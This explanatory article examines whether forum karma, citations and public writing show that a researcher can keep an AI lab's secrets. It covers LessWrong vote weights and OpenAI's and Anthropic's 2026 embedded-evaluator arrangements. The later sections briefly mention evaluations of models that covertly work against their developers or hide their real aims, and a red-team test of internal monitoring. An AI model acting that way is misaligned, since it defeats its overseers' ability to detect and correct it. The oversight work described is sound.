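# Public writing and forum reputation as evidence of a researcher's trustworthiness

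## What does it mean to trust a researcher with a lab's secrets?

Suppose an AI lab is deciding whether to show its unpublished work to an outside researcher. She lives in another country, and nobody at the lab has met her. For ten years she has written online under the same name, publishing several hundred posts and comments about machine learning and its dangers, as well as a few papers. These writings and the scores readers have given them make up her public record, which is nearly everything the lab knows about her. Her research is plainly good, but the lab still has to judge whether she would keep what she saw confidential.

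In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, much of a person's public record may be on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Welcome to LessWrong!*, the site's introduction, describes LessWrong as a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for researchers who work on keeping powerful AI in line with human values. Both sites display a user's karma, the total of the weighted votes on their posts and comments.

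The Alignment Forum uses the word "trust" about its members, but in a sense that doesn't help a lab much. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a guide from the forum's administrators, reports that in 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's writing to the site. The administrators kept the group small because the power to promote "requires significant trust". Membership shows confidence in a researcher's work and in her taste in other people's research, but the process doesn't test whether she can keep a secret.

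### What the lab has to protect

The most obvious asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND, an American research organisation, called them a developer's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because anyone who copies them can use the model immediately and with almost no restrictions.

An outside researcher may never need a copy of a model's weights, but she may well need to know how the lab designed and trained the model, and that knowledge is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Labs can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights are very small.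 Experts at the workshop behind the study said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use it, but anyone who has them can apply it to successive generations of models.

A lab's secrets also include unreleased results, such as a failed training run or a launch date, and security weaknesses, such as an unpatched server or a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Some of what a lab knows is also an infohazard, true information whose spread could cause harm, such as a method for getting usable weapons advice out of a public model. An infohazard may matter for decades, whereas a launch date stops mattering on the day of the launch.

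Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 routes by which an adversary could obtain insights, including bribery, planting a candidate in the hiring process, approaching former employees, and drawing information out of people in conversation. The twenty specialists they consulted gave the highest priority to these human routes, including employees letting something slip in casual talk or a conference presentation. Remote work adds a few more routes, such as a stranger reading the screen in a shared office. These are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, so they are better evidence of what security people worry about than of how often these things happen.

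### Four traits behind one word

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. If a lab lets a visitor read one document on a locked machine with an employee in the room, it has her cooperation and hardly needs to trust her. Once she has understood a training method and gone home, the lab can't monitor what she tells other people about it. It has to trust her with whatever its controls can't protect, including some of its best ideas.

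Mayer and colleagues also separated trust from three qualities that earn it: ability, benevolence towards the truster, and integrity. For a lab with secrets, a more useful list is research competence, honesty, discretion and loyalty. Discretion is the ability and habit of not revealing, deliberately or accidentally, what one was told in confidence. Loyalty is willingness to put an obligation to a person, employer or cause above competing interests. Competence and honesty match ability and integrity fairly well, and loyalty is a narrower form of benevolence. The 1995 model has no separate category for discretion. It could count as ability, but it differs from the ability to produce good papers, and a lab that doesn't distinguish the two will tend to check a researcher's papers and overlook discretion.

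It is easy to have one of these traits and lack another:

- **Competence without discretion.** At a conference someone asks a gifted researcher why a popular method keeps failing. She gets interested in the question and explains the answer, which is her host's unpublished result.
- **Honesty without discretion.** A man who cannot bear to mislead anyone hears the question "have they tried this yet?" and refuses to answer so awkwardly that everyone at the table knows they have.
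- **Loyalty without honesty.** An employee devoted to the lab leaves a failed safety test out of a report to spare it embarrassment.
- **Discretion without loyalty to the lab.** A spy has to be excellent at keeping secrets, starting with her own.

### Loyalty to whom?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* gives a working definition of loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an association one values for its own sake, despite possible harm to oneself, to protect or at least not endanger the other party's interests. People owe honesty to everybody but loyalty only to particular people and groups, and the groups need not deserve it. A crime family, for example, can command a great deal of loyalty. Asking whether a researcher is loyal therefore requires specifying to whom.

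Suppose that after the researcher joins the lab, a junior colleague tells her in confidence that the lab is about to release a model with a serious flaw. If she puts her employer first, she will tell only a manager. If she puts the colleague first, she will tell nobody, and if she puts the public first, she might go to a regulator or a newspaper. If she cares most about a cause, such as reducing the danger from AI, she will do whichever of these she thinks serves it, and her colleagues may find it hard to guess which.

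Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be loyal to a cause. In 1908, Josiah Royce defined loyalty as devotion to a cause. Others reserve the word for ties to people and groups, and call sticking to a principle integrity. The dispute is partly about words, but it explains how a lab can see disloyalty in the same act that a former employee sees as integrity, even when both understand the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer can forfeit loyalty through serious failure, and weightier claims can override it.

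The stranger with ten years of posts is probably attached to a field, a community or a cause, but not to a lab she has never visited. The lab can reasonably ask her to keep a specific promise even after it becomes inconvenient, which is a narrower demand than loyalty.

### Discretion as a skill

Keeping that promise takes skill as well as good intentions. The LessWrong user Raemon has written that he used to voice thoughts before remembering that they rested on private information, and that he improved over several years of deliberate practice. He complained that hardly anyone treats confidentiality as a skill to learn or check for. Employers ask people to sign non-disclosure agreements without asking whether they have the skills to honour them. Organisations promise confidentiality to people who report problems, but he knew of cases where they had hired the staff who would receive those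 reports without checking for that ability.

Raemon described much of the skill as noticing, mid-conversation, that the talk is heading towards something confidential, early enough to slow down or change the subject. Someone had suggested that he keep two mental pictures of an organisation, one of what the public knows and one of what insiders know, and speak from only one at a time. He knew at least two people for whom this seemed to work. It did not yet work for him, though he had barely tried it.

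Secrets get harder to keep as their number grows. In the discussion after a talk Raemon gave on the subject, one participant said that someone who holds ten or a hundred small secrets must check every sentence against all of them, which at some point interferes with thinking clearly. A prolific public writer has to do this for everything she publishes. She also has to watch for combinations of public statements that together point to a secret, as one commenter advised organisations to do. If our researcher has written about one training technique every month for years and stops the month after she sees the lab's work, attentive readers may draw the right conclusion. To be discreet, she might have to keep writing as if she had learned nothing, which is harder than staying quiet and in tension with honesty.

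She also has to know who talks to whom. In one of Raemon's examples, Alice tells Bob something that he may pass on to Dave, as long as it never reaches Charlie. Bob can meet that condition only if he knows whether Dave and Charlie are in touch. Raemon's social circles are close to charitable grantmaking, where an idle remark about a friend can affect whether the friend gets a grant.

People also differ on what keeping a secret means. Some treat it as an oath, while others mean only that each person who knows will tell, on average, fewer than one other person. Some secrets must be kept for life and others only until a controversy passes. Ben Pace, who took part in the same discussion, said that he would much sooner accept a secret for three months than for four years. A lab that asks for a single blanket promise is asking researchers to keep both short-term secrets, such as a launch date,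 and long-term ones, such as an infohazard.

Last, a discreet person knows her own limits, and a lab learns more if she describes them than if she answers "yes, of course" when asked whether she can keep a secret. Raemon had almost never heard anyone say how often they leak secrets, such as two out of ten. He tells people that he has leaked at least one important thing in recent years and has not counted the secrets he kept. One commenter was more specific. They would not lie to protect a secret, so they could refuse to elaborate but could not promise to hide that the secret existed. They also had a three-year-old who could read and sometimes asked aloud what a phrase on the screen meant.

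This is one man's account and the replies to it, some of which count against it. A commenter who had spent more than twenty years at companies with non-disclosure agreements described annual training videos, rules about what may go on shared systems, and classes with tests for anyone who wants to speak publicly for the company. Raemon granted that his impression came mostly from small, new organisations. Another commenter said that neither they nor a friend could remember leaking anything explicitly labelled a secret. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who leak by accident often don't notice.

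John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked Raemon a harder question. If part of keeping a secret is hiding that there is one, how can anybody show that they have kept secrets before? Raemon's reply was mostly about agreeing in advance on what secrecy means, which helps with misunderstandings but doesn't answer Wentworth's question. Pace thought that people learn whether someone can keep secrets by sharing small ones over repeated dealings. The remote stranger has had no such dealings with the lab, and her public record could show only the secrets she failed to keep.

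### Four kinds of disclosure

A person breaches confidentiality by disclosing or taking information in violation of an obligation to protect it, whatever the motive. People use the word "leak" for acts that have little else in common, and ten years of a researcher's posts are better evidence about some of these acts than about others.

In theft for gain, an engineer copies training code and takes it to a competitor in return for money or a better job. The engineer has failed in honesty and loyalty to the employer, but may still be discreet. Someone planning such a theft has every reason to keep their public writing unremarkable, so a lack of warning signs there is weak evidence of trustworthiness.

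A researcher can be indiscreet through carelessness alone, without any other fault. Posts are poor evidence of carelessness because their author wrote them alone and had time to delete a sentence, while the slips that worry security specialists happen in speech. Quick replies in a comment thread are closer to unguarded talk. Occasionally a post is itself indiscreet, as when it repeats something a friend told the author in private.

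Unauthorised disclosure on principle is the case where someone knowingly breaks the obligation because they think a larger good requires it, for instance by sending internal documents to a journalist. Here public writing can be directly relevant, since people state their views on secrecy. One commenter under Raemon's post announced that they were bad at keeping secrets, did not enjoy it, and considered secrets harmful to the greater good. The tone was half joking, but a lab would still want to have read it. Now suppose that our researcher once wrote that she would go public if an employer concealed a serious danger. That sentence tells the lab something about disclosure on principle. It is silent on whether she leaves her laptop open on a train, and if it bears on theft for gain at all, it probably counts slightly in her favour. (The parties do not always agree on which kind of act took place,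 either. An employer may see a leak where the employee sees a request for comments on a draft, and OpenAI's dismissals for alleged leaks have led to disagreement of that sort.)

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that the law protects from retaliation even if it reveals confidential information. An employee who tells a regulator that the lab falsified a safety test may be making one. She could have the same motive, and even the same documents, as the colleague who went to the journalist. Whether the law protects her depends on what she reports, who receives it, and which country's law applies. If an applicant's old posts say she would report an employer who broke the law, she has described a protected disclosure, and a lab would be wrong to treat the statement as a sign that she is likely to leak.

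## What do forum karma and citation counts measure?

A lab that looks up the researcher on LessWrong sees her karma before it reads any of her posts. Hovering over a username shows the person's karma, the date they joined, and how many posts and comments they have written. Karma is easy to read as a rating of trustworthiness, partly because the site describes it in those terms. LessWrong explains in its FAQ that high-karma users have heavier votes so that people who have "earned the community's respect and trust" have more influence than newcomers. The kind of trust karma reflects depends on how the site calculates it from votes.

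### From a vote to a total

LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. It also asks them to judge each post or comment separately and not to downvote everything in someone's history. Clicking the button casts an ordinary vote, and holding it down casts a strong one. Each vote changes the score of the post or comment and the author's karma by a whole number of points.

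The size of a vote depends on the voter's own karma. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Strong votes grow much further. A page on vote strength by the LessWrong user jimrandomh and others lists the weights:

| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
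| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The weight of a strong vote grows roughly logarithmically with the voter's karma. Going from 1,000 karma to 10,000 adds three points to a strong vote, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds another four.

Since 2022, comments have also had a second pair of buttons, for agreeing and disagreeing, so readers can reward a well-argued comment that they think is wrong. The EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good), copied the feature from LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's user guide, only the first vote, for appreciation, affects the author's karma. But a post's score can still mix approval with agreement, because LessWrong introduced the agreement vote for comments. Readers who want their side to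 win also have a reason to keep using the karma vote, because only that vote moves a comment up the page.

According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, LessWrong shows two karma scores for a member, a main one that combines both sites and a second for the Alignment Forum alone. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. When someone with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on one of these posts, both of its scores change. The administrators usually offer Alignment Forum membership only after several existing members are excited to see a person's work, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Everyone else can submit a post for review, or publish on LessWrong, where a member may promote it.

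Alignment Forum karma therefore comes from a small group of specialists, which should make it the better of the two numbers for judging research. The forum's founders hoped that voting would serve some of the functions of peer review. But specialists also prefer some topics to others. In an AI Alignment Forum survey, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical alignment research averaged 4.4 and typical forecasting of advanced AI averaged 2.2. A theorist and a forecaster of equal skill would probably have rather different scores.

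### Two authors with very different records

Suppose one author's karma comes entirely from 2,000 comments averaging 3 karma each, and another's comes entirely from 20 posts averaging 150. The first author has 6,000 karma and the second has 3,000.

A comment can reach three points with one ordinary vote from an established user and one from a newer user, or with a single strong vote from someone with 100 karma. Two readers who upvoted every comment could have produced the whole 6,000, if the weights of their votes stayed the same. A post needs 75 voters to reach 150 points if each casts an ordinary vote worth 2 points, or 19 if they all cast 8-point strong votes. The smaller total therefore shows approval from a wider group, while the larger one mainly shows that its owner comments a lot.

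The site treats the two almost alike. Their ordinary votes are both worth 2 points, and their strong votes are worth 8 and 7.

Some forum users have noticed that writing many comments can earn high karma. *Revisiting the karma system* (Arepo, 2022) started a debate on the EA Forum, which uses the same vote weights as LessWrong (EA Forum, *Vote strength*). One participant, MichaelStJules, had posted the fifth-largest number of comments on the forum. He thought he ranked so high in karma mainly because he had written many comments that received one or two ordinary upvotes each. Stefan Schubert, who otherwise favoured weighted voting, agreed that the system gave too much credit for quantity.

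Averaging karma per comment would correct for volume, but it would penalise people for answering questions in threads that hardly anyone reads. MichaelStJules suggested dividing an author's total karma by the number of votes received and using the result as one factor in vote power. In the example, if the first author's comments each drew two votes and the second author's posts each drew 75, the results are 1.5 and 2. These are close despite the very different records because the measure reflects the average weight of the votes, not how many people cast them. Another participant, Charles He, objected that this measure would also encourage people to aim for zingers. MichaelStJules agreed that it might reward preaching to a minority of keen supporters while everyone else abstained.

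A lab can learn more by ignoring the karma total and reading the posts. Hovering over an item's score shows how many votes it received. If the lab wants to judge a researcher's discretion, the 2,000 quick comments may be more useful than the 20 polished posts, regardless of their scores.

### Who decides what scores well?

Arepo's main complaint was that heavily weighted votes let a fairly small number of people decide what everyone else sees. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen posts and already had a strong vote worth 5 points, close to 6. Comments are especially affected because they get few votes, so one or two strong votes can determine their position. MichaelStJules added that one established user could push a new post off the front page with an anonymous strong downvote.

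Some of the replies were persuasive. Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, had looked at that site's traffic and found that many of the most active voters use a page listing all posts, where a negative score tends to attract some extra attention. MichaelStJules and Arepo answered that they seldom looked past the front page of the EA Forum. Another user, Pablo, asked whether anyone abused strong downvotes often enough to matter, and MichaelStJules had anecdotes but no data.

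The gap in voting power is smaller in practice than in theory. One commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was appalled that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. This is possible in theory, but a 16-point vote requires 500,000 karma, and another commenter noted that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000. Below 25,000 karma, a strong vote is worth at most 9 points. A newcomer's strong vote is worth 1 point, rising to 2 at 10 karma.

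Conformity is a harder problem because it can reinforce itself. In a 2025 *Poll* on the EA Forum, a user asked whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. The worry was that people who hold the dominant views get more upvotes, gain voting power, and use it to upvote others who agree with them, while dissenters get downvoted and stop posting. The usual defence is that high-karma users have better judgement and are less likely to be trolls or sockpuppets (extra accounts that one person runs while posing as someone else). One user replied in *Vote power should scale with karma* that weighted votes helped keep moderation manageable, and that they agreed with the result in most cases where posts fell below zero. Another user thought that letting vote strength range from 2 to 8 points was too much, and described reasonable comments on animal welfare sinking after a couple of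 heavy downvotes.

Schubert had gone further in the 2022 debate. He wanted a larger gap between light and heavy votes so that he could see what the best-informed users thought. Guy Raveh replied that long activity on a forum may show that someone knows what other users think, but is a bad guide to whether they know about the world. Charles He judged from the list of top scorers that they had a better grasp of reality than most people, although he thought the list left out some 95 per cent of the movement's talented members. These are all impressions from people inside the system. Raveh's point still matters to a lab, since a high score is decent evidence that a researcher understands her community and gets on with it, but doesn't establish that a company the community distrusts could safely host her.

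Linch, another participant, suggested an experiment that ranked posts by weighted and by unweighted karma, but admitted that a true ranking to compare them with would be hard to find. LessWrong's yearly review, in which users vote again on older posts, could supply one, but the same community votes in it, so a close match could mean only that the community's tastes are stable. A panel of outside experts who rated posts without seeing the scores would be a better test. Without such a test, the case for weighted votes as a measure of quality rests mostly on argument and personal experience.

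### Why the same work can earn different scores

Arepo also thought that scores had inflated over the years, but conceded that the forum's growth made the effect hard to measure. Part of the inflation follows from the voting rules. Ordinary upvotes from 60 readers with less than 1,000 karma add 60 points to a post, but the same readers would add 120 points to an equally good post some years later, once they had all passed 1,000. The rules have also changed. Strong votes were introduced in 2018, and since February 2020 LessWrong has capped ordinary votes at 2 points, down from 3. It would therefore be a mistake to compare our researcher's early posts with her recent ones by score alone.

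Audience size matters even more. Suppose each vote is worth 2 points. If 40 people can follow a technical post and 35 of them upvote it, it scores 70. If 150 people upvote a post about a community quarrel and 30 downvote it, it scores 240. The technical post pleased a larger share of its voters, but most votes are upvotes, so a topic on which everyone has an opinion tends to score higher. Charles He noticed a related pattern on the EA Forum, where useful everyday comments got ordinary upvotes while contributions to a heated fight got strong upvotes.

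By 2022 the EA Forum was subtracting 25 points from community posts when it ranked its front page. Holly Morgan counted 13 posts there and found that only about half were about anything other than the community. Linch proposed a penalty of 75 or 100 points. Such a penalty lowers a post's position on the page but doesn't reduce the author's karma.

Exposure also varies for reasons that have little to do with merit. LessWrong's moderators feature an average of three posts a week and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically more than half of the subscribers open the email. A lab may reasonably count the moderators' choice in a post's favour, but being featured also brings the post thousands of extra potential voters. Early comments have an advantage too. One user pointed out under the FAQ that good early comments stay at the top and keep collecting votes,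 while good late ones go unnoticed, and proposed ranking comments by upvotes per view.

Voters don't always judge a comment independently of its current score. A commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) described voting to move a comment's total toward what they thought it should be. If two comments both deserved about 10 points and one stood at 18, this user might strongly downvote that one to bring it down to 10. A strong downvote can therefore come from a reader who thinks the comment is good but overrated.

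### EigenKarma

EigenKarma drops the single public karma total. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for the alignment field, had a working prototype by early 2023. An upvote also records a little trust in the author, and that trust passes on to the people the author has upvoted. Each reader then has a personal network and sees only the karma that comes through it.

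A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a reader has upvoted Ann and Ben equally often, so that each holds half of the reader's trust. A quarter of Ann's upvotes and half of Ben's have gone to a stranger, Kim. Kim then receives an eighth of the reader's trust through Ann and a quarter through Ben, or three eighths in total. A thousand fake accounts that upvote Kim add nothing, because the reader has never trusted any of them. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, works on a similar principle. In the 2022 debate, Raveh explained that it sets a page's weight by adding up the weights of the pages that link to it, which mathematically means finding an eigenvector of the table of links. That is presumably where the "eigen" comes from.

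The developers thought grantmakers could use the system to see which applicants scored well with a chosen group of researchers, though they warned that it would not replace proper checks. A lab could do the same with its own staff as the starting group. Our remote researcher might then have a high score if people at the lab had upvoted her work, or no score if they had never come across it. Critics worried about the second case, in which newcomers stay invisible because nobody yet trusts them. They also found a privacy problem, since anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted.

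The AI safety research organisation Apart Research, Superlinear Prizes, and a few other communities trialled EigenKarma. LessWrong did not adopt it and still gives each user one public karma total. Even if it had, an upvote would still be a judgement about a piece of writing, and Ann can be an excellent judge of research without knowing whether Kim can keep a secret.

### Citations and the h-index

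A researcher's citation count goes up by one whenever another paper lists one of hers in its references. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index to keep volume from dominating such counts. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each, but she doesn't have 21 papers with at least 21 each. If the points in the earlier example were citations, spread evenly, the author of 2,000 short pieces would have an h-index of 3 and the author of 20 long ones would have an h-index of 20, which reverses their order. But the second author could not get beyond 20 without publishing more papers, even if one of her existing papers founded a new field.

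Citing someone requires writing a paper, which takes more effort than upvoting a post, and the people who do it usually know the subject. Citation counts still share many of karma's distortions. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and papers in large fields have more potential citers. Survey articles collect many citations because they are convenient to cite. A citation that refutes a paper counts as much as one that builds on it, and most counts give each of fifty co-authors full credit. People also buy citations and manipulate votes. A researcher who publishes mainly on forums may have a tiny h-index and still be one of the most widely read people in her specialty.

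### The secrets that leave no trace

Suppose three researchers each have 3,000 karma and an h-index of 20. Over ten years, the first learned ten important secrets and kept them all. The second learned ten and told two of them to friends, who kept quiet. Nobody told the third any secrets. A lab can't tell these researchers apart by their scores, because every point and citation came from something they published that somebody else liked or used.

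Discretion can lower a researcher's karma score. If she drops a planned post because it would reveal an unpublished result that a friend told her about in confidence, she loses the karma it would have earned. A less careful author might publish the post. Readers would probably upvote it, because they would want to see more posts like it and most wouldn't know that the author had promised to keep the result quiet.

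## How do AI labs use reputation when they grant access?

No AI lab appears to have said publicly that it considers forum karma when deciding whether to grant a researcher access. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave outside researchers unusually deep access in 2026. They have described the terms in some detail but have said much less about why they trusted those researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed outside evaluators' expertise and past dealings. OpenAI describes its outside testers as having "deep expertise" in evaluating the capabilities and risks of advanced models, which is a claim about competence. Anthropic came closer to talking about trust. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, it said it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluation firms that are new to it while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A firm's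 history with Anthropic therefore affects how freely the firm can publish. Neither company appears to have said the same about a history of posts or papers.

Public reputation probably plays a part, since a lab must have heard of people before it can invite them, and safety researchers often become known through what they publish. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early access to a small group of outside safety researchers, about five to ten by one participant's recollection. It didn't advertise the programme, so the researchers' public work may have helped them get invited, though this is an inference. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement that covered even the programme's existence, so OpenAI relied at least partly on a contract to keep it secret.

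A lab may also have direct evidence about a researcher, as in a later case at Anthropic. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, had nearly finished a project on models that hide their real aims. The researcher then became a contractor at Anthropic to rerun some experiments with employee-level access to models. The contract imposed strict confidentiality during and after the work, with the exceptions that American law makes for reporting suspected crimes to officials or lawyers. Members of Anthropic's safety staff collaborated on the project, so the lab could examine the work itself and get to know the researcher, both of which are better evidence than a karma total.

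Job advertisements are similarly limited evidence. A lab that invites applicants to send a blog post or independent research is most likely checking whether they can do the job. The invitation shows that public writing can help someone get hired, but not that the lab reads it for signs of discretion.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

In 2026, the labs hosted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems. Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, each had one researcher at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. According to Reuters, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

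OpenAI also had most of the control over what was published. It received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

The escort and the on-site laptops made it harder to copy a file. But if one of the two visitors had learned an unpublished training technique in July, OpenAI would have had to rely on that person's discretion from August 12 on.

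Reuters reported no criteria for choosing either the organisations or the two individuals, but OpenAI already knew METR well. The Alignment Forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that METR had informally piloted pre-release testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, some of which had also given it non-public access. According to METR's list of its work, it advised on OpenAI's safety experiments for an openly released model in 2025 and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a month before the pilot.

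### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI labs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access". This is more commonly called employee-level access, and it means that outsiders can use internal systems and documents, and talk to staff, almost as employees can.

Anthropic set out its version on October 15. Reuters described three tiers:

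| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the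 redacted information.

Anthropic has given METR its most generous terms, but it still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the basic design of a model). Architecture is a good example of the algorithmic insights discussed earlier. The withheld material includes some of the information that Anthropic would most have to trust visitors to keep confidential.

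METR had reached this position in steps. It reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in October 2025. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to look for weaknesses. METR reviewed more risk reports that spring and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Three weeks after publishing a summary of that evaluation, METR had six people inside Anthropic.

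SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, may be at an earlier stage of the same process. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report, then began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Ben Pace described something similar in the discussion of Raemon's talk: people learn whether someone can keep secrets by sharing small ones first. But Anthropic hasn't presented the tiers as a test of discretion, and the steps could equally reflect growing confidence in the quality of METR's and SecureBio's work.

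In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before deciding what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, whereas the nonprofits it was talking to would use their own funds. A commercial partner has a strong reason to keep the lab's secrets, but the same reason could make it slow to publish bad news. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

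### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own task:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
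- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. When OpenAI announced the agreements, the two were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, of the systems that are supposed to catch such misbehaviour.
- Transluce will examine whether the safety evaluations that OpenAI carries out after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

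OpenAI matches assessors' access to their task. In the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the staff responsible. It also said it wanted to work with organisations with diverse expertise and approaches, which is a reason to have several assessors but doesn't explain why OpenAI picked these four.

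Apollo's terms are the best evidence of how much OpenAI trusts its visitors. Apollo's researchers may investigate only agreed claims about particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that the researchers may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

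Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of a stricter rule for conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system failed for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A researcher who repeated the engineer's remark on a forum would therefore break the agreement, even if the remark were true and important.

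Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought all four organisations were good choices but agreed that the access didn't match Altman's pledge.

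METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is useful for comparing them. Anthropic gives METR close to an employee's access and a standing invitation to talk to staff. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, although METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR had the same public reputation in both negotiations, so reputation can't explain the difference. Most of it must come from the companies' own policies, and perhaps from their separate experience of working with METR.

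### The organisation and the person it sends

Both labs announced agreements with organisations, but neither has published criteria for the individuals who get access. Their employers seem to do much of the vetting.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) reports that the organisation carries out background and reference checks when it hires. It then trains new staff individually in confidentiality, including through mock conversations in which someone asks them sensitive questions. These steps answer part of Raemon's complaint that organisations promise confidentiality without checking whether their people have the skill to keep it. Mock conversations also test whether someone lets information slip in speech, which edited posts can't show.

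METR doesn't rely on skill alone. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the details of unreleased models to the staff directly involved. They refer to a model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. The policy also warns about less obvious leaks:

- A calendar entry may show up on the screen outside a meeting room.
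- Telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model helps them work out which models it does have.
- An employee who bets on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge.

METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them. Apollo Research tries to show sensitive information to as few people as practical. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

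These are the organisations' own descriptions, and a lab would want to check them, but the measures give it something to inspect that an individual seldom has. They also produce a record of failures, and an organisation that reports its failures shows a lab how it behaves when something goes wrong. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information.

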